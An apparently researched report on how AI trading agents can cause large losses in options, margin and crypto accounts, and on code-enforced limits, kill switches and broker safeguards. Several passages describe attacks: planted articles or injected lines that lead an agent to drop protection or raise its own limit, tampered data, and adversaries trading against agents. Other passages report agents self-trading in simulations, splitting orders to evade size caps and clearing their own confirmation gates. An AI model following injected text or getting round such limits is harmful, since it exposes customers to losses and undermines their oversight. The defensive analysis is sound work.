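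A short sale has no maximum loss. The customer borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later, hoping the price has fallen. If the agent sells 100 borrowed shares at $50, the account receives $5,000 from the sale. If the stock then rises to $120, buying the shares back costs $12,000. The $7,000 loss uses up the customer's $5,000 deposit and leaves the customer owing $2,000. At $200 a share, the customer would owe $10,000.

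When Robinhood supported only stocks, its agents could place only "long" orders, which ruled out short sales. A broker can easily enforce that rule by checking that the account owns the shares the agent wants to sell, but options are harder to police.

### How options work

A US stock option gives its buyer the right to trade 100 shares at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before an expiry date. A call is a right to buy the shares, and a put is a right to sell them. The buyer pays the seller a premium for this right.

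Suppose a stock trades at $105, and the customer pays $1.50 a share, or $150, for a put on 100 shares with a strike price of $95. If the stock falls to $80, the customer can buy 100 shares for $8,000 and use the put to sell them for $9,500. The profit, after the $150 premium, is $1,350. If the stock stays above $95, the customer lets the put lapse and loses the premium. An option buyer can't lose more than the premium, so an agent that only buys options, and pays cash for them, can't lose more than its deposit.

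The seller gets the opposite result. They keep the $150 if the stock stays above $95 and lose $1,350 if it falls to $80. The seller can't let the option lapse, because only the buyer decides whether to use it. The seller's loss on a put is largest if the stock falls to zero, while the loss on a call has no limit because there is no cap on how high a stock's price can rise.

### The bull put spread

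Traders often limit the risk of selling one option by buying another. In a bull put spread, the customer sells a put and buys a second one with a lower strike price and the same expiry date. The trade makes money if the stock rises, stays level or falls only a little.

In Wang and Saxena's example, the customer sells a put with a strike price of $100, buys one with a strike price of $95 and collects a net $1 a share. Suppose that, on 100 shares, the first put brings in $250 and the second costs $150, so the customer receives $100. If the stock ends above $100, both puts expire worthless and the customer keeps the $100. If it ends below $95, the put the customer bought gains a dollar for every further dollar the other one loses. The customer can lose at most the $5 difference between the strike prices minus the $1 received, or $400 on the 100 shares.

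Without the bought put, the sold put is an uncovered option. If the company fails, the customer has to pay $10,000 for worthless shares. After subtracting the $100, the loss is $9,900, about 25 times as much.

The following table compares the two positions at expiry, assuming the agent trades one contract in a margin account holding $5,000:

| Stock price | Result with both puts | Result without the bought put | Account balance without the bought put |
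|---|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | +$100 | +$100 | $5,100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 | $4,800 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 | $4,600 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 | $3,100 |
| $49 | −$400 | −$5,000 | $0 |
| $30 | −$400 | −$6,900 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 | −$4,900 |

If the stock falls to $30, the customer has to pay $10,000 for shares worth $3,000. The $100 premium reduces the loss to $6,900, so the customer loses the $5,000 deposit and owes $1,900. With both puts, the account would still hold $4,600.

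The table uses Wang and Saxena's assumption that the customer receives $100 either way. If the agent never bought the second put, the customer would save the $150 and receive the full $250. The maximum loss would then be $9,750, and the customer would owe $1,750 if the stock were at $30.

The agent can open the uncovered position with only $5,000 because a margin account doesn't have to hold enough cash to cover the worst case. The broker can ask for more money as the stock falls, or close the position, but if the stock collapses overnight, the broker may again be too late to do either.

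The same mistake is worse with calls because the loss keeps growing as the stock rises. Suppose the agent means to sell a call with a strike price of $100 and buy another at $105, but never buys the second call. If it collected $1 a share for the call it sold, the customer loses $9,900 with the stock at $200 and $19,900 with the stock at $300.

Professionals trading without AI have also caused this kind of loss. Wang and Saxena describe a fund that sold uncovered natural-gas options. After an 18% price spike in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe their broker more.

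### Why the faulty ticket looks routine

The correct ticket lists the sale of one put with a $100 strike price, the purchase of one with a $95 strike price, and $100 coming in. The faulty ticket lists only the sale, with $250 coming in. The stock, expiry date and number of contracts match, and both trades profit if the stock rises. A customer who checks only that the agent chose the right company and direction would have little reason to reject the faulty ticket, and might prefer it because it brings in more money.

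The only stock order that can lose without limit is a short sale, and reviewers and software already check for those. With options, the agent can follow the customer's view of whether the stock will rise or fall and still turn a limited possible loss into a much larger one.

An attacker could cause this without lying. Suppose the agent has opened one bull put spread a month for a year, and the stock has never fallen below $95. The bought puts have cost $1,800 and paid nothing. An article that calls such puts a drag on returns would be correct about those 12 months, and it might lead the agent to stop buying them. Wang and Saxena point out that a filter for false claims or hidden instructions would not block text like this. An attacker could also tamper directly with the order, or with the maximum-loss figure the agent receives.

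The agent can reach the same position through two tickets that are each reasonable on their own. If it sends the two halves of the spread separately, the customer may approve the sale and miss the request for the purchase. Or, if the customer approves both, the agent might later propose selling the $95 put to recover some of its cost. The sale looks harmless because the account already owns that put and would receive cash for it, but it removes the protection from the put the customer sold earlier. To notice the danger, the customer would have to remember that earlier sale.

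If the $95 put sells for $20, the maximum loss on the whole position rises from $400 to $9,880. A confirmation screen that lists only the maximum loss of each order on its own would not show this increase, so it has to show how the order changes the maximum loss on the whole position.

### When options turn into shares

When a put's buyer uses it, the seller's forced purchase of the shares is called assignment, and it can happen before the expiry date.

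Some brokers let customers sell a put only if the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. For a put on 100 shares with a strike price of $100, the account has to set aside $10,000. If the stock falls to $80 and the put is assigned, the account pays $10,000 for shares worth $8,000. The customer can't lose more than the cash set aside, but now owns shares that they may not have wanted and that can keep falling. An agent that checks only its cash balance might also mistake the $10,000 payment for a loss.

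Assignment can even undo the protection in a correctly built spread. Suppose the stock closes at $97 on the Friday both puts expire. The customer's $95 put expires worthless, but the buyer of the $100 put exercises it, so the customer pays $10,000 for 100 shares and holds them unprotected. If the stock opens at $80 on Monday, the customer has lost $1,900 on a trade that was supposed to lose no more than $400.

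The danger grows quickly with the number of contracts. A $5,000 account appears to cover 12 of these spreads, whose combined maximum loss is $4,800. But if the stock closes at $97, assignment leaves the account with 1,200 shares that cost $120,000. If the stock then opens at $87 on Monday, the total loss is $14,400, and the customer owes $9,400.

A broker or agent can avoid this by closing the spreads before they expire. That may cost a little more than holding them to expiration, but the $400 limit then holds as long as the agent closes both puts together. The customer may also be assigned early. If that leaves them with 100 shares while the stock is at $80, the put at $95 still protects them, but they lose that protection if the agent sells the put for $1,500 and keeps the shares.

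### When the account falls below zero

If the uncovered put leaves the account $1,900 below zero, the broker may ask the customer to pay that amount. The customer agreement and the margin agreement determine whether the broker can take the money from the customer's main account without asking.

Under Robinhood's employee test terms, the customer's margin agreement governs margin borrowing, and the customer's other agreements take priority if they conflict with the test terms. A rule that keeps the agent out of the main account therefore doesn't, by itself, stop the broker from using that account to cover losses.

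Before allowing an agent to borrow, a customer should check whether the broker can use one account as security for debts in another, move money between them or sell investments in the main account. If the broker has those rights, it could cover the $1,900 debt by selling shares the agent was never allowed to trade. If it doesn't, the customer still owes the $1,900 but has more control over how to pay it.

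In crypto futures, the trader puts up collateral to support a larger position. Suppose a customer has $5,000 and assigns $1,000 of it to a $10,000 bet that bitcoin will rise. With isolated collateral, only the $1,000 supports that bet. A 10% fall uses it up, and the other $4,000 is safe as long as the exchange closes the position in time.

With shared collateral, the whole $5,000 backs the position, so it can stay open through a fall of nearly 50%. This helps if bitcoin drops 15% and then recovers, because the exchange doesn't close the position before the recovery. But if bitcoin keeps falling, the customer loses $5,000 instead of $1,000.

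If the shared collateral pool contains only the agent's $5,000, one bad bet can use up the money backing the others. If the pool also contains the customer's own holdings, the agent can lose those without ever placing an order to sell them. A separate account name doesn't guarantee separate collateral, so the customer has to check what the exchange counts as collateral.

### Losing money to the other side of a trade

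An agent that can't withdraw money can still lose it to someone else by trading at a bad price, as with the obscure coin in the earlier example. Options add many more thinly traded markets, because a single stock can have options at dozens of strike prices and expiry dates, and few people may be trading any particular one.

In a thin market, the gap between the buying and selling prices can be very wide. Suppose an option is worth about $1 a share, but sellers ask $1.40 and buyers offer only $0.60. If the agent buys 35 contracts, each covering 100 shares, it pays $4,900. If it sells them an hour later at $0.60 a share, it gets back $2,100. The account's history shows two ordinary trades and no withdrawal, but the customer has lost $2,800 to whoever took the other side, even though the stock price hasn't moved.

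An attacker could try to cause such trades deliberately. Wang and Saxena describe one who works out an agent's habits from public trading records, prompts it to trade and then takes the other side at a favorable price. Each trade can be small and look ordinary, so the attacker can repeat it. The agent doesn't have to sell an option or borrow money, so banning uncovered options wouldn't prevent the attack.

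This attack isn't easy to carry out, however. Most retail options orders go to a few large trading firms, so an outsider can reach the agent's order only if it enters an auction or waits on an exchange. The agent must also follow fixed rules and account for most of the trading in that option, or its trading pattern will be hard to see. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent, from this attack or any other cause.

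The agent can also overpay in a busier market. Options become more expensive when traders expect a large price move, such as before an earnings announcement, and usually get cheaper once the news is out. In another of Wang and Saxena's examples, an agent buys a 30-day call with a strike price equal to the stock's current price. The call's price implies annual volatility of 80% before the event and 25% after it. The stock has to rise more than 8.7% for the agent to make money. An agent that buys because of exaggerated claims about the event may be right that the stock will rise and still lose money to the call's seller.

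An agent that overpays with borrowed money can leave the customer in debt. Suppose a broker lends $5,000 toward a $10,000 purchase of a thinly traded stock, and the agent pays twice what the shares are worth. Selling the shares would raise $5,000, just enough to repay the loan, so the customer's own $5,000 is lost. If the stock's price then falls, the customer would still owe the broker money after selling the shares.

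### Three ways to restore the limit

The simplest protection is to make the agent's account cash-only. Customers can also restrict the agent to options trades with a capped loss, or make sure that the main account doesn't add to the agent's buying power. These measures protect against different losses:

| Cause of the loss | Cash-only account | Capped-loss options only | No buying power from the main account |
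|---|---|---|---|
| Stock bought with borrowed money | Prevents borrowing | No effect | Limits the loan |
| Short sale | Prevents it | No effect | Limits its size |
| Uncovered option | Prevents it | Prevents it | Limits its size |
| Assignment | Limits the loss to the cash held | Can still exceed the expected maximum | Limits the position the account can support |
| Bad price in a thin market | Limits the loss to the cash held | No protection against overpaying | Limits the size of the trade |

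A cash-only account protects against the most causes of these losses, and nobody has to judge individual trades. The agent can't sell the $100 put in a $5,000 account, because it would need to set aside $10,000. The customer gives up the larger gains that borrowing can bring, but borrowing is hard to justify when the agent has a short trading record.

A cash account can still show a negative balance. Robinhood's help page *With margin investing disabled, why do I have an account deficit?* suggests that this happens to some customers. One possible cause is a bank transfer that fails after the agent has spent the money. If the agent used a $5,000 transfer to buy stock that then fell to $3,000, the account would be $2,000 short. The customer would still have the $5,000 in the bank, so the total loss would be $2,000.

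Customers who want an agent to trade options can allow spreads but ban uncovered selling. Blocking only orders with no maximum loss wouldn't be enough, because the uncovered put has a maximum loss of $9,900, almost twice the $5,000 deposit. The broker also needs to compare each order's maximum loss with the money in the account, which code can do before the order goes out.

The agent should send both halves of the spread to the market as a single order, so that it can't end up with only the risky half. The same applies when it closes the position. If it closes the halves separately, buying back the put it sold before selling the one it bought keeps the customer protected throughout.

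The customer's existing permissions can undermine these precautions. About half of the systems that Wang and Saxena scored can expose the customer to unlimited losses. At several brokers, the agent inherits the options permissions of the person who connected it, so a customer who was approved to sell uncovered calls years ago may pass that permission to an agent without thinking about it. US brokers base the approval on the customer's experience and finances, not on the software. Wang and Saxena suggest giving agents their own, lower permission level, and report that Robinhood's order tool doesn't offer uncovered selling at any level.

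Keeping the agent from using the main account's buying power limits how much it can lose. Suppose the customer has $5,000 in the agent's account and $95,000 in cash in the main one. If the agent can borrow against only the $5,000, it can buy up to $10,000 of stock. If the broker counts both accounts, the agent can buy up to $200,000. A 10% fall in the stock would then cost the customer $20,000, four times the money set aside for the agent.

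This restriction applies before a trade and does not limit the broker's right to recover a debt afterward. A broker could refuse to let the agent borrow against the $95,000 and still take $1,900 from that money if the agent's account fell below zero. A customer who wants to lose no more than the deposit therefore needs to keep the agent from going into debt.

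## Automatic limits enforced outside the model

A cash-only account keeps an agent from running up debts, but the agent can still lose every dollar in it. Automatic limits can prevent some of those losses and stop others partway. Each limit is a rule in software outside the model. The software checks a few numbers, then allows an order, rejects it or takes away the agent's permission to trade.

For an agent with its own $5,000 account, a customer might choose these settings:

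| Limit | What the rule reads | Example setting | What happens past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value | Quantity × price | $500 | The order fails |
| Daily count and turnover | Number and total value of the day's orders | 10 orders and $2,500 | New orders fail until the next day |
| Price collar | Order price and current market price | 2% apart | The order fails |
| Concentration | One holding, including open orders, as a share of the account | 20% | The order fails |
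| Maximum loss before entry | How much the order adds to the most the account could lose | $500 | The order fails |
| Drawdown breaker | Account value and its highest value so far | 10% below the peak | The agent needs approval for every purchase |
| Kill switch | A command from the customer or an automatic trigger | None | The broker blocks new orders and cancels open ones |

The right settings depend on the agent's job. An agent that buys $500 of an index fund every month needs only one order a month, but it would reach the 20% concentration limit after two purchases.

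### Why a limit in the prompt is weaker

A customer could type "never spend more than $500 on one order" into the chat, but this has the same weakness as telling an agent to ask before trading. If an attacker plants a line claiming that the customer has raised the limit to $5,000, the model may follow that line instead of the customer's instruction. Code that compares the order's value with $500 is unaffected by either text. Wang and Saxena therefore give a system only partial credit for a safeguard that depends on the model following an instruction.

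A limit in the prompt can also fail without an attacker, because the model has to keep track of it through a long session and add up its earlier orders correctly. An agent could lose track of a spending limit when its session restarts, just as Lobstar Wilde lost track of its tokens.

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested both a reminder in the prompt and limits in code. The study ran 1,680 sessions in which Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in a simulated market. In half the sessions, the model had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply. In the other half, it acted as a market maker, which offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to earn the difference between the two prices. A market maker can accidentally trade with itself if its new buy order meets its own earlier sell order.

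Without any limits, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions. Adding a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct to the prompt reduced this to 2 of 30. Neither model traded with itself when code rejected any order that would match one of the account's own orders. Sonnet still tried to place 16 such orders, so the result doesn't show that it had learned to behave better.

The reminder also cut Haiku's completed trading by about a fifth. It had no detectable benefit for Haiku, which rarely traded with itself even without it.

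Like Coinbase's permission settings, a limit in code must be kept where the agent can't change it. It must also take its numbers from the broker's records instead of from the agent. The 61% loss in *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, came from an agent that kept selling a stock because false data showed that it still owned shares. The trading records stayed correct, so a rule against short selling based on those records would have rejected the sales as soon as the shares ran out.

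### Checks on a single order

An order-value limit is least exact for market orders. They have no set price, so the software has to estimate their value from the latest quote.

A price collar rejects orders too far from the current market price. If the stock trades at $50 and the collar is 2%, the agent can't offer more than $51 to buy or accept less than $49 to sell. Options need a wider collar, but even a 10% collar would have stopped the agent in the earlier example from paying $1.40 for an option worth about $1.

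Wang and Saxena recommend that brokers measure the collar against the quoted spread and reject market orders for options with a wide spread. They also recommend tighter limits close to expiry, when an option's price can change fastest.

A price collar can fail if its reference price is wrong. Suppose an attacker is the only person selling an obscure coin worth one cent, and asks five cents for it. Software that treats the lowest asking price as the market price will let the agent pay five cents. Checking recent trades or another exchange would make this attack harder, though the attacker may be able to influence those prices too.

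The maximum-loss check catches orders that have a small value but could lose a lot. Selling the uncovered put in the earlier example brings in $250, so it passes a $500 cap on order value. But it adds $9,750 to the most the account could lose, so it fails a $500 maximum-loss limit. The complete bull put spread adds only $400 to the possible loss, so it passes.

Wang and Saxena suggest calculating the maximum loss for each half of a spread as well, because one half may fill without the other. A strict version of this rule would reject every spread of that kind in a $5,000 account, since the sold put alone could lose $9,750. A broker that guarantees that both halves fill together could reasonably check only the combined loss when the agent opens the position. It would need to check again if the agent later tried to close one half.

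### Checks on the total

If each order is checked separately, an agent can get around a size limit by splitting a large order into smaller ones. In the simulations by Nandi and colleagues, the per-order limit rejects an order for 60 lots, the simulator's unit of quantity, but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. A limit on the total size of the account's open orders prevents this.

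A customer with a $500 order cap has the same problem, because ten orders could put the whole $5,000 into one stock. A 20% concentration limit would stop the agent after two orders, but only if the limit counts unfilled orders. Otherwise, the agent could place ten limit orders while it still owned none of the stock, and each would appear to take the holding from zero to 10%.

An agent can also lose money by trading too often, even if each order is reasonable. Suppose it moves the whole $5,000 in and out of a broad fund ten times a day, making 20 one-way trades. The fund trades at about $50, with a five-cent gap between the buying and selling prices. Each trade costs half of that gap, or 0.05%, which is $2.50 at first. That comes to about 1% of the account a day. After 20 trading days and 400 trades, the account has lost:

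1 − 0.9995^400 ≈ 18%

The account loses about $900 even if the fund's price never moves. A price collar would allow every order, because each one buys or sells a sensible investment at a fair price. A $500 order cap wouldn't help much either, because the agent could trade the same amount in about 200 smaller orders a day.

A limit of 10 orders a day would reduce the loss only to about 9.5% if each order still used the whole account. A turnover limit works better because it caps the amount traded. If the agent can trade only $2,500 a day, it pays at most $1.25 a day, or about 0.5% of the account over the 20 days.

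Trading this quickly is difficult in a US cash account because stock sales take a day to settle. Crypto trades have no such delay.

### What limits cost a well-behaved agent

The per-order checks and the cap on total open orders ended Sonnet's self-trading, but they also reduced its legitimate trading. Its two-sided fills (the quantity it both bought and sold) fell by about 15%.

The cap on total open orders caused little of the lost trading, accounting for only 9 of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders. Another 63 broke a limit on how many different prices the account could quote at once. Loosening that limit might have restored much of the trading without allowing any self-trading, although Nandi and colleagues didn't test this. A broker that records the reason for each rejection can find rules like this and adjust them.

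When the task was simply to buy, neither model set off any alerts, but the cap on open orders still lowered the share of the purchase that Haiku completed by about 5 percentage points.

These costs don't translate directly to retail customers. Each session lasted 12 minutes and involved one asset, and few people ask an agent to make markets. Both models came from Anthropic, and 7% to 8% of the sessions were incomplete because the simulator couldn't read a model's reply. For someone buying a fund once a month, sensible limits should cost almost nothing.

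An agent that learns its order was rejected for exceeding $500 can correct the mistake, but it can also get around the cap by sending two smaller orders. This is another reason to combine an order cap with a limit on the total across orders.

### Drawdown breakers

A drawdown breaker looks at the account's results instead of its orders. It calculates how far the account has fallen from its peak:

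(peak value − current value) ÷ peak value

If the account grows from $5,000 to $6,000, a 10% breaker trips at $5,400, while the customer is still $400 ahead. The software has to adjust the peak for deposits and withdrawals. Otherwise, withdrawing $1,000 from the $6,000 account would look like a 17% loss.

Wang and Saxena recommend setting daily loss limits in code, which work like a drawdown breaker but reset each day. The agent that trades too often loses about 1% a day, so it would never reach a 2% daily limit, but it would trip a 10% drawdown breaker on the eleventh day.

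A breaker that is too sensitive will trip when nothing is wrong. Under the volatility formula used earlier, an account invested entirely in a stock with 40% annual volatility typically moves 11.5% in a month, so a 10% breaker would trip often. That setting would suit a broad fund with 15% volatility much better, because the fund typically moves 4.3% in a month.

The breaker also acts only after the account has lost money. If the whole account is in one stock that opens 40% lower, the account loses 40% before the breaker can act. A 20% concentration limit would limit the loss from the same fall to 8%.

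The customer also has to decide what happens after the breaker trips. Requiring approval for new purchases is safer than selling everything, which might lock in a temporary loss or get very poor prices for thinly traded investments. AllPath's breaker was also meant to bring back human approval, but it never tripped. The agent shouldn't be able to reset the breaker.

### Kill switches

A kill switch stops an agent immediately. The EU requires professional firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency.

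Disconnecting an agent may do less than a full kill switch, because the agent's open orders can stay in the market. A full kill switch first blocks new orders and then cancels existing ones. If it cancelled first, the agent could place the same orders again before it was blocked.

To cancel the agent's orders without cancelling the customer's, a broker has to know which orders are the agent's. The European Commission says professional firms must always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order. A separate account makes this easy for a retail broker. If the agent shares the customer's ordinary account, the broker has to label each order.

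Cancelling every order would also remove any stop-losses, so a good kill switch would keep those or ask the customer about them.

The customer may also be asleep when the agent goes wrong, so some triggers should be automatic. Ten rejected orders in a minute, for example, suggest the agent is stuck in a loop.

### Why orders that reduce risk need an exemption

AllPath's order caps never block orders to close an option position, and a daily order limit needs a similar exemption for sales. Otherwise, an agent that has used all ten of its orders for the day can't sell a stock that starts to fall.

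The simulated limits in *TradeGauntlet* can stop an account from placing new orders if it cancels more than 90% of its recent ones, but the account can always cancel its existing orders. The block covers new market orders, apparently including those that would close a position.

An exemption needs a precise definition because not every sale reduces risk. If the account owns 10 shares, selling 10 reduces its risk, but selling 15 creates a short position of five shares. The software also has to count open orders, or the agent could place two separate orders to sell the same 10 shares.

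With options, the best test is whether the order lowers the maximum loss on the whole position. Selling only the protective put from a bull put spread fails this test, so it shouldn't qualify.

Exempting sales from the turnover limit doesn't bring back the problem of constant trading, because an agent that can buy only $2,500 a day soon runs out of investments to sell. The exemption roughly doubles the most it can spend on trading costs over 20 days, from 0.5% to 1% of the account, not counting the cost of selling what it already owned.

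A 2% price collar could block a stop-loss in a fast market, but removing the collar would let an attacker buy the agent's holdings far too cheaply. A wider collar for exits, perhaps 10% for an ordinary stock, is a reasonable compromise. If the price falls further, the broker could alert the customer and let them decide.

### Knight Capital and SEC Rule 15c3-5

A limit can fail to prevent large losses if no software enforces it. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital, which had such a limit, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

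According to an order the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued in October 2013, Knight had missed one of its eight servers when it installed new trading software. The new software reused a setting that switched on old code still present on that server. The old code did not detect when it had filled a customer's request, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

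The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so capping order size wouldn't have helped much. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers malfunction too.

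The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) had introduced it less than two years before the loss. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one.

*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that have an inappropriate price or size or look like duplicates. The rule covers mistakes that build up over a short period as well as those in a single order, so it addresses the kind of failure Knight had.

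The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. It can hand some other compliance checks to a customer, but only if that customer is also a registered broker. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

These controls mainly protect the broker and the market. A customer who loses all $5,000 in a cash account owes the broker nothing, so the loss wouldn't exceed any credit limit. An agent could also lose 18% of the account through constant trading without breaking the broker's limits. A customer who wants protection from such losses needs separate limits based on how much they are willing to lose. Fewer than half of the order-placing systems that Wang and Saxena scored enforce any pre-trade limit outside the model.

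### RTS 6 and the EU's 2026 guidance

RTS 6 is more specific than the US rule about which checks a firm needs. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and limits on the number of messages a firm sends. The collars must work over a period of time as well as on each order. Otherwise, an agent could pay 2% more than the last price on each of five purchases in a row and end up about 10% above the original price.

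Before using a new algorithm, a firm must also set limits on how many instruments and markets the algorithm can trade in, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it can build. The European Commission advises firms to set these limits cautiously and to monitor a new algorithm more closely. A retail customer could similarly start an agent with one or two stocks and a low order cap.

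In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published guidance titled *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It followed a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which regulators began because of a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had such controls, but their quality varied and some weren't robust. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

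ESMA says that a trade is algorithmic if software chooses its timing, price or quantity, even if a person authorizes it before it goes to the market. A firm covered by RTS 6 therefore can't avoid automatic limits by having a person confirm each trade. Software that only tells a trader about an opportunity doesn't count as algorithmic trading, provided the trader chooses the details and no algorithm carries out the trade.

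Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA suggests they consider retesting when they change a threshold or how a kill switch works. It also warns that several small adjustments can add up to a large one. Testing AllPath's faulty concentration limit with an order that should fail would have revealed the mistake.

Retraining or modifying a machine-learning model is another reason to retest. A retail customer's agent can start using a changed model without any change to the account's settings. If Anthropic or OpenAI updates the model behind the agent, the same instruction may produce more or larger orders. The customer may want to lower the limits until they have seen how the new version trades.

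## What brokers' and developers' systems enforce in practice

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena published what they describe as the first measurement of the safeguards in AI agents that trade options. Of the 26 systems they scored, 17 can place an order without a person having to approve it, 13 can incur an unlimited loss, and none has software that checks whether the information behind an order is genuine. Interactive Brokers has since made a product change that alters some of these counts.

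### From 765 projects to 26 systems

Wang and Saxena ran six searches on GitHub and found 765 separate projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 468, which they read. To qualify, a project had to use a language model to make, propose or veto decisions about options, or offer tools that let a model do so. It also had to read options data and have enough public documentation for them to score it.

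Only 215 projects qualified. Of the rejected ones, 114 weren't trading systems, 52 were trading bots whose decisions didn't involve a language model, and 46 were copies of other projects.

Developers created 198 of the 215 GitHub projects in 2026, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around an online contest. The broker Alpaca was the contest's lead partner, and the rules required every entry to trade options. About three quarters of the projects have no stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to code they like, so few people probably use them. The number of new projects is therefore a poor guide to how much money is at risk.

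The 26 scored systems include eight interfaces from brokers and exchanges, two academic systems and seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars. Those 17 are all the systems Wang and Saxena found of these kinds. They chose the other nine from less popular projects to cover a range of designs, so those nine are useful as examples but not for estimating how common a safeguard is.

### How the scoring works

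Wang and Saxena rated each system on two five-step scales, one for how freely it can act and one for the riskiest options order it can place:

| Step | Freedom to act | Systems | Riskiest options order | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives advice only | 4 | None | 4 |
| 1 | The model can only veto trades | 2 | Buying options | 1 |
| 2 | A person approves every order | 3 | Spreads with a capped loss | 2 |
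| 3 | The gate is agent-clearable, off by default or removable | 7 | Selling options backed by shares or cash | 5 |
| 4 | No gate | 10 | Selling uncovered options | 14 |

The ratings are for the most permissive set-up in the documentation and the highest options approval a customer can get. Robinhood is at step 3 for freedom to act, even though a customer who leaves Trade Approvals on has to approve every order. tastytrade counts among the 13, even though a customer whose account isn't approved for uncovered options can't suffer an unlimited loss from selling them. The results show what some customers could set up, which may be riskier than what most customers have.

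Each system is also scored on 18 safeguards. A safeguard gets full credit if code, configuration or the platform's rules enforce it outside the model. It gets partial credit if it is optional, if it depends on the model following an instruction, or if the agent can clear it. A safeguard that the documentation doesn't mention gets no credit.

The open-source trading platform lumibot has some version of 17 of the 18 safeguards but gets full credit for none of them. Nearly all are instructions to the model or settings that the user may turn on.

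### Gates that come off

Twenty-two of the 26 systems can place orders, though at least three of them trade only with simulated money. Ten of the 22 have no confirmation gate. Another seven have a gate that may never involve a person, because the agent can satisfy it alone, the user has to switch it on, or the documentation explains how to turn it off.

These confirmation steps fail in different ways. tastytrade's agent can obtain and use its own confirmation token. schwab-mcp, an unofficial connection to the broker Charles Schwab, sends each order to the chat service Discord for the user to approve, but a documented flag called "jesus-take-the-wheel" turns this off. Agentic-Trader automatically approves any trade that passes its checks and notifies the user on Slack afterward.

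Only Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and Vida required a person to approve every order in every documented configuration. Vida, an assistant for trading on the crypto exchange Deribit, gives its user up to 30 seconds to respond. In the remaining two of the 22 systems, ordinary code chooses the trades and the model can only reject them.

### The eight broker interfaces

A weakness in a broker's interface can affect every customer who turns it on. The table gives Wang and Saxena's results for all eight, with a ninth row for the trading mode that Interactive Brokers added after they scored it:

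| Interface | Confirmation gate | Options orders the agent can place or draft | Worst loss | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKX | None | Any, including uncovered | Unlimited | None |
| Public | None | Any, including uncovered | Unlimited | None |
| Webull | None | Any, including uncovered | Unlimited | None that applies to options |
| tastytrade | Agent-clearable | Any the account is approved for | Unlimited | Yes |
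| TradeStation | Customer approves every order | Any the account is approved for | Unlimited | Customer's approval |
| Interactive Brokers, standard mode | Customer approves every order | Any the account is approved for | Unlimited | Customer's approval |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading (new) | None for each order | Options without margin or short selling | Probably the cash set aside | Yes |
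| Alpaca | None | Covered calls, cash-secured puts, spreads | Assignment | Partial |
| Robinhood | Optional | Covered calls, cash-secured puts, spreads (disputed) | Assignment | Partial |

OKX, Public and Webull have the weakest protection, with no gate, no limit and access to uncovered options. Webull's weakness looks like an oversight, because its code includes caps on the value and quantity of an order but doesn't apply them to options orders. The entries for OKX, Public, Webull and Alpaca date from Wang and Saxena's snapshot and may be out of date, since brokers revise these interfaces often.

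"Assignment" in the table means that the loss is capped but can be large. As in the earlier example, a spread that ends in assignment can lose more than the account holds.

tastytrade's announcement could give customers the wrong impression. tastytrade tells them that placing or changing an order "requires a separate confirmation before it is sent". That is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the agent can supply the confirmation. A customer could reasonably expect to be the one confirming.

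### Why approved orders can still lose without limit

Interactive Brokers and TradeStation ask customers to approve every order, yet Wang and Saxena put both in the unlimited-loss group. Even with that approval step, the account's permissions determine what kinds of orders can be placed. At Interactive Brokers, a customer with the highest options approval, Level 4, can sell uncovered calls, so an agent connected to that account can draft such an order. If the customer approves it, perhaps because the ticket looks like an ordinary spread, the potential loss is unlimited.

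TradeStation likewise says that every order needs explicit confirmation and that its connection inherits all of the account's trading permissions and risk controls. The company presents these inherited limits as a protection, since the AI can't exceed what the customer is already allowed to do. That helps a customer with limited permissions, but it doesn't prevent the AI from trading uncovered options in an account that already allows them.

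It is also unclear how strictly TradeStation requires confirmation for orders. In a February post about connecting Claude, TradeStation said users see a prompt the first time the model uses each tool and can grant access once or always. The tools named in the post only read data. If the same prompt also served as the confirmation for orders, choosing "always" would let the model place later orders without confirmation. TradeStation hasn't published the connection's code or a list of its tools, so outsiders can't check whether the broker itself enforces confirmation.

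### Interactive Brokers drops the mandatory gate

Interactive Brokers (2026) introduced its Claude connection on June 1 with the promise, "The Client Approves Every Trade." Three weeks later, the company let the agent draft options and futures trades as well. In August, it still told customers on its product page that "Instructions never become orders automatically."

On October 21, Interactive Brokers announced Autonomous Trading, which lets an agent submit orders without the client approving each one. The standard mode still requires approval, but under Wang and Saxena's rules, an approval step doesn't count as mandatory if a documented option removes it. Rescoring Interactive Brokers would raise the number of systems that can trade without a mandatory human step from 17 to 18. TradeStation would then be the only one of the eight brokers that always requires approval.

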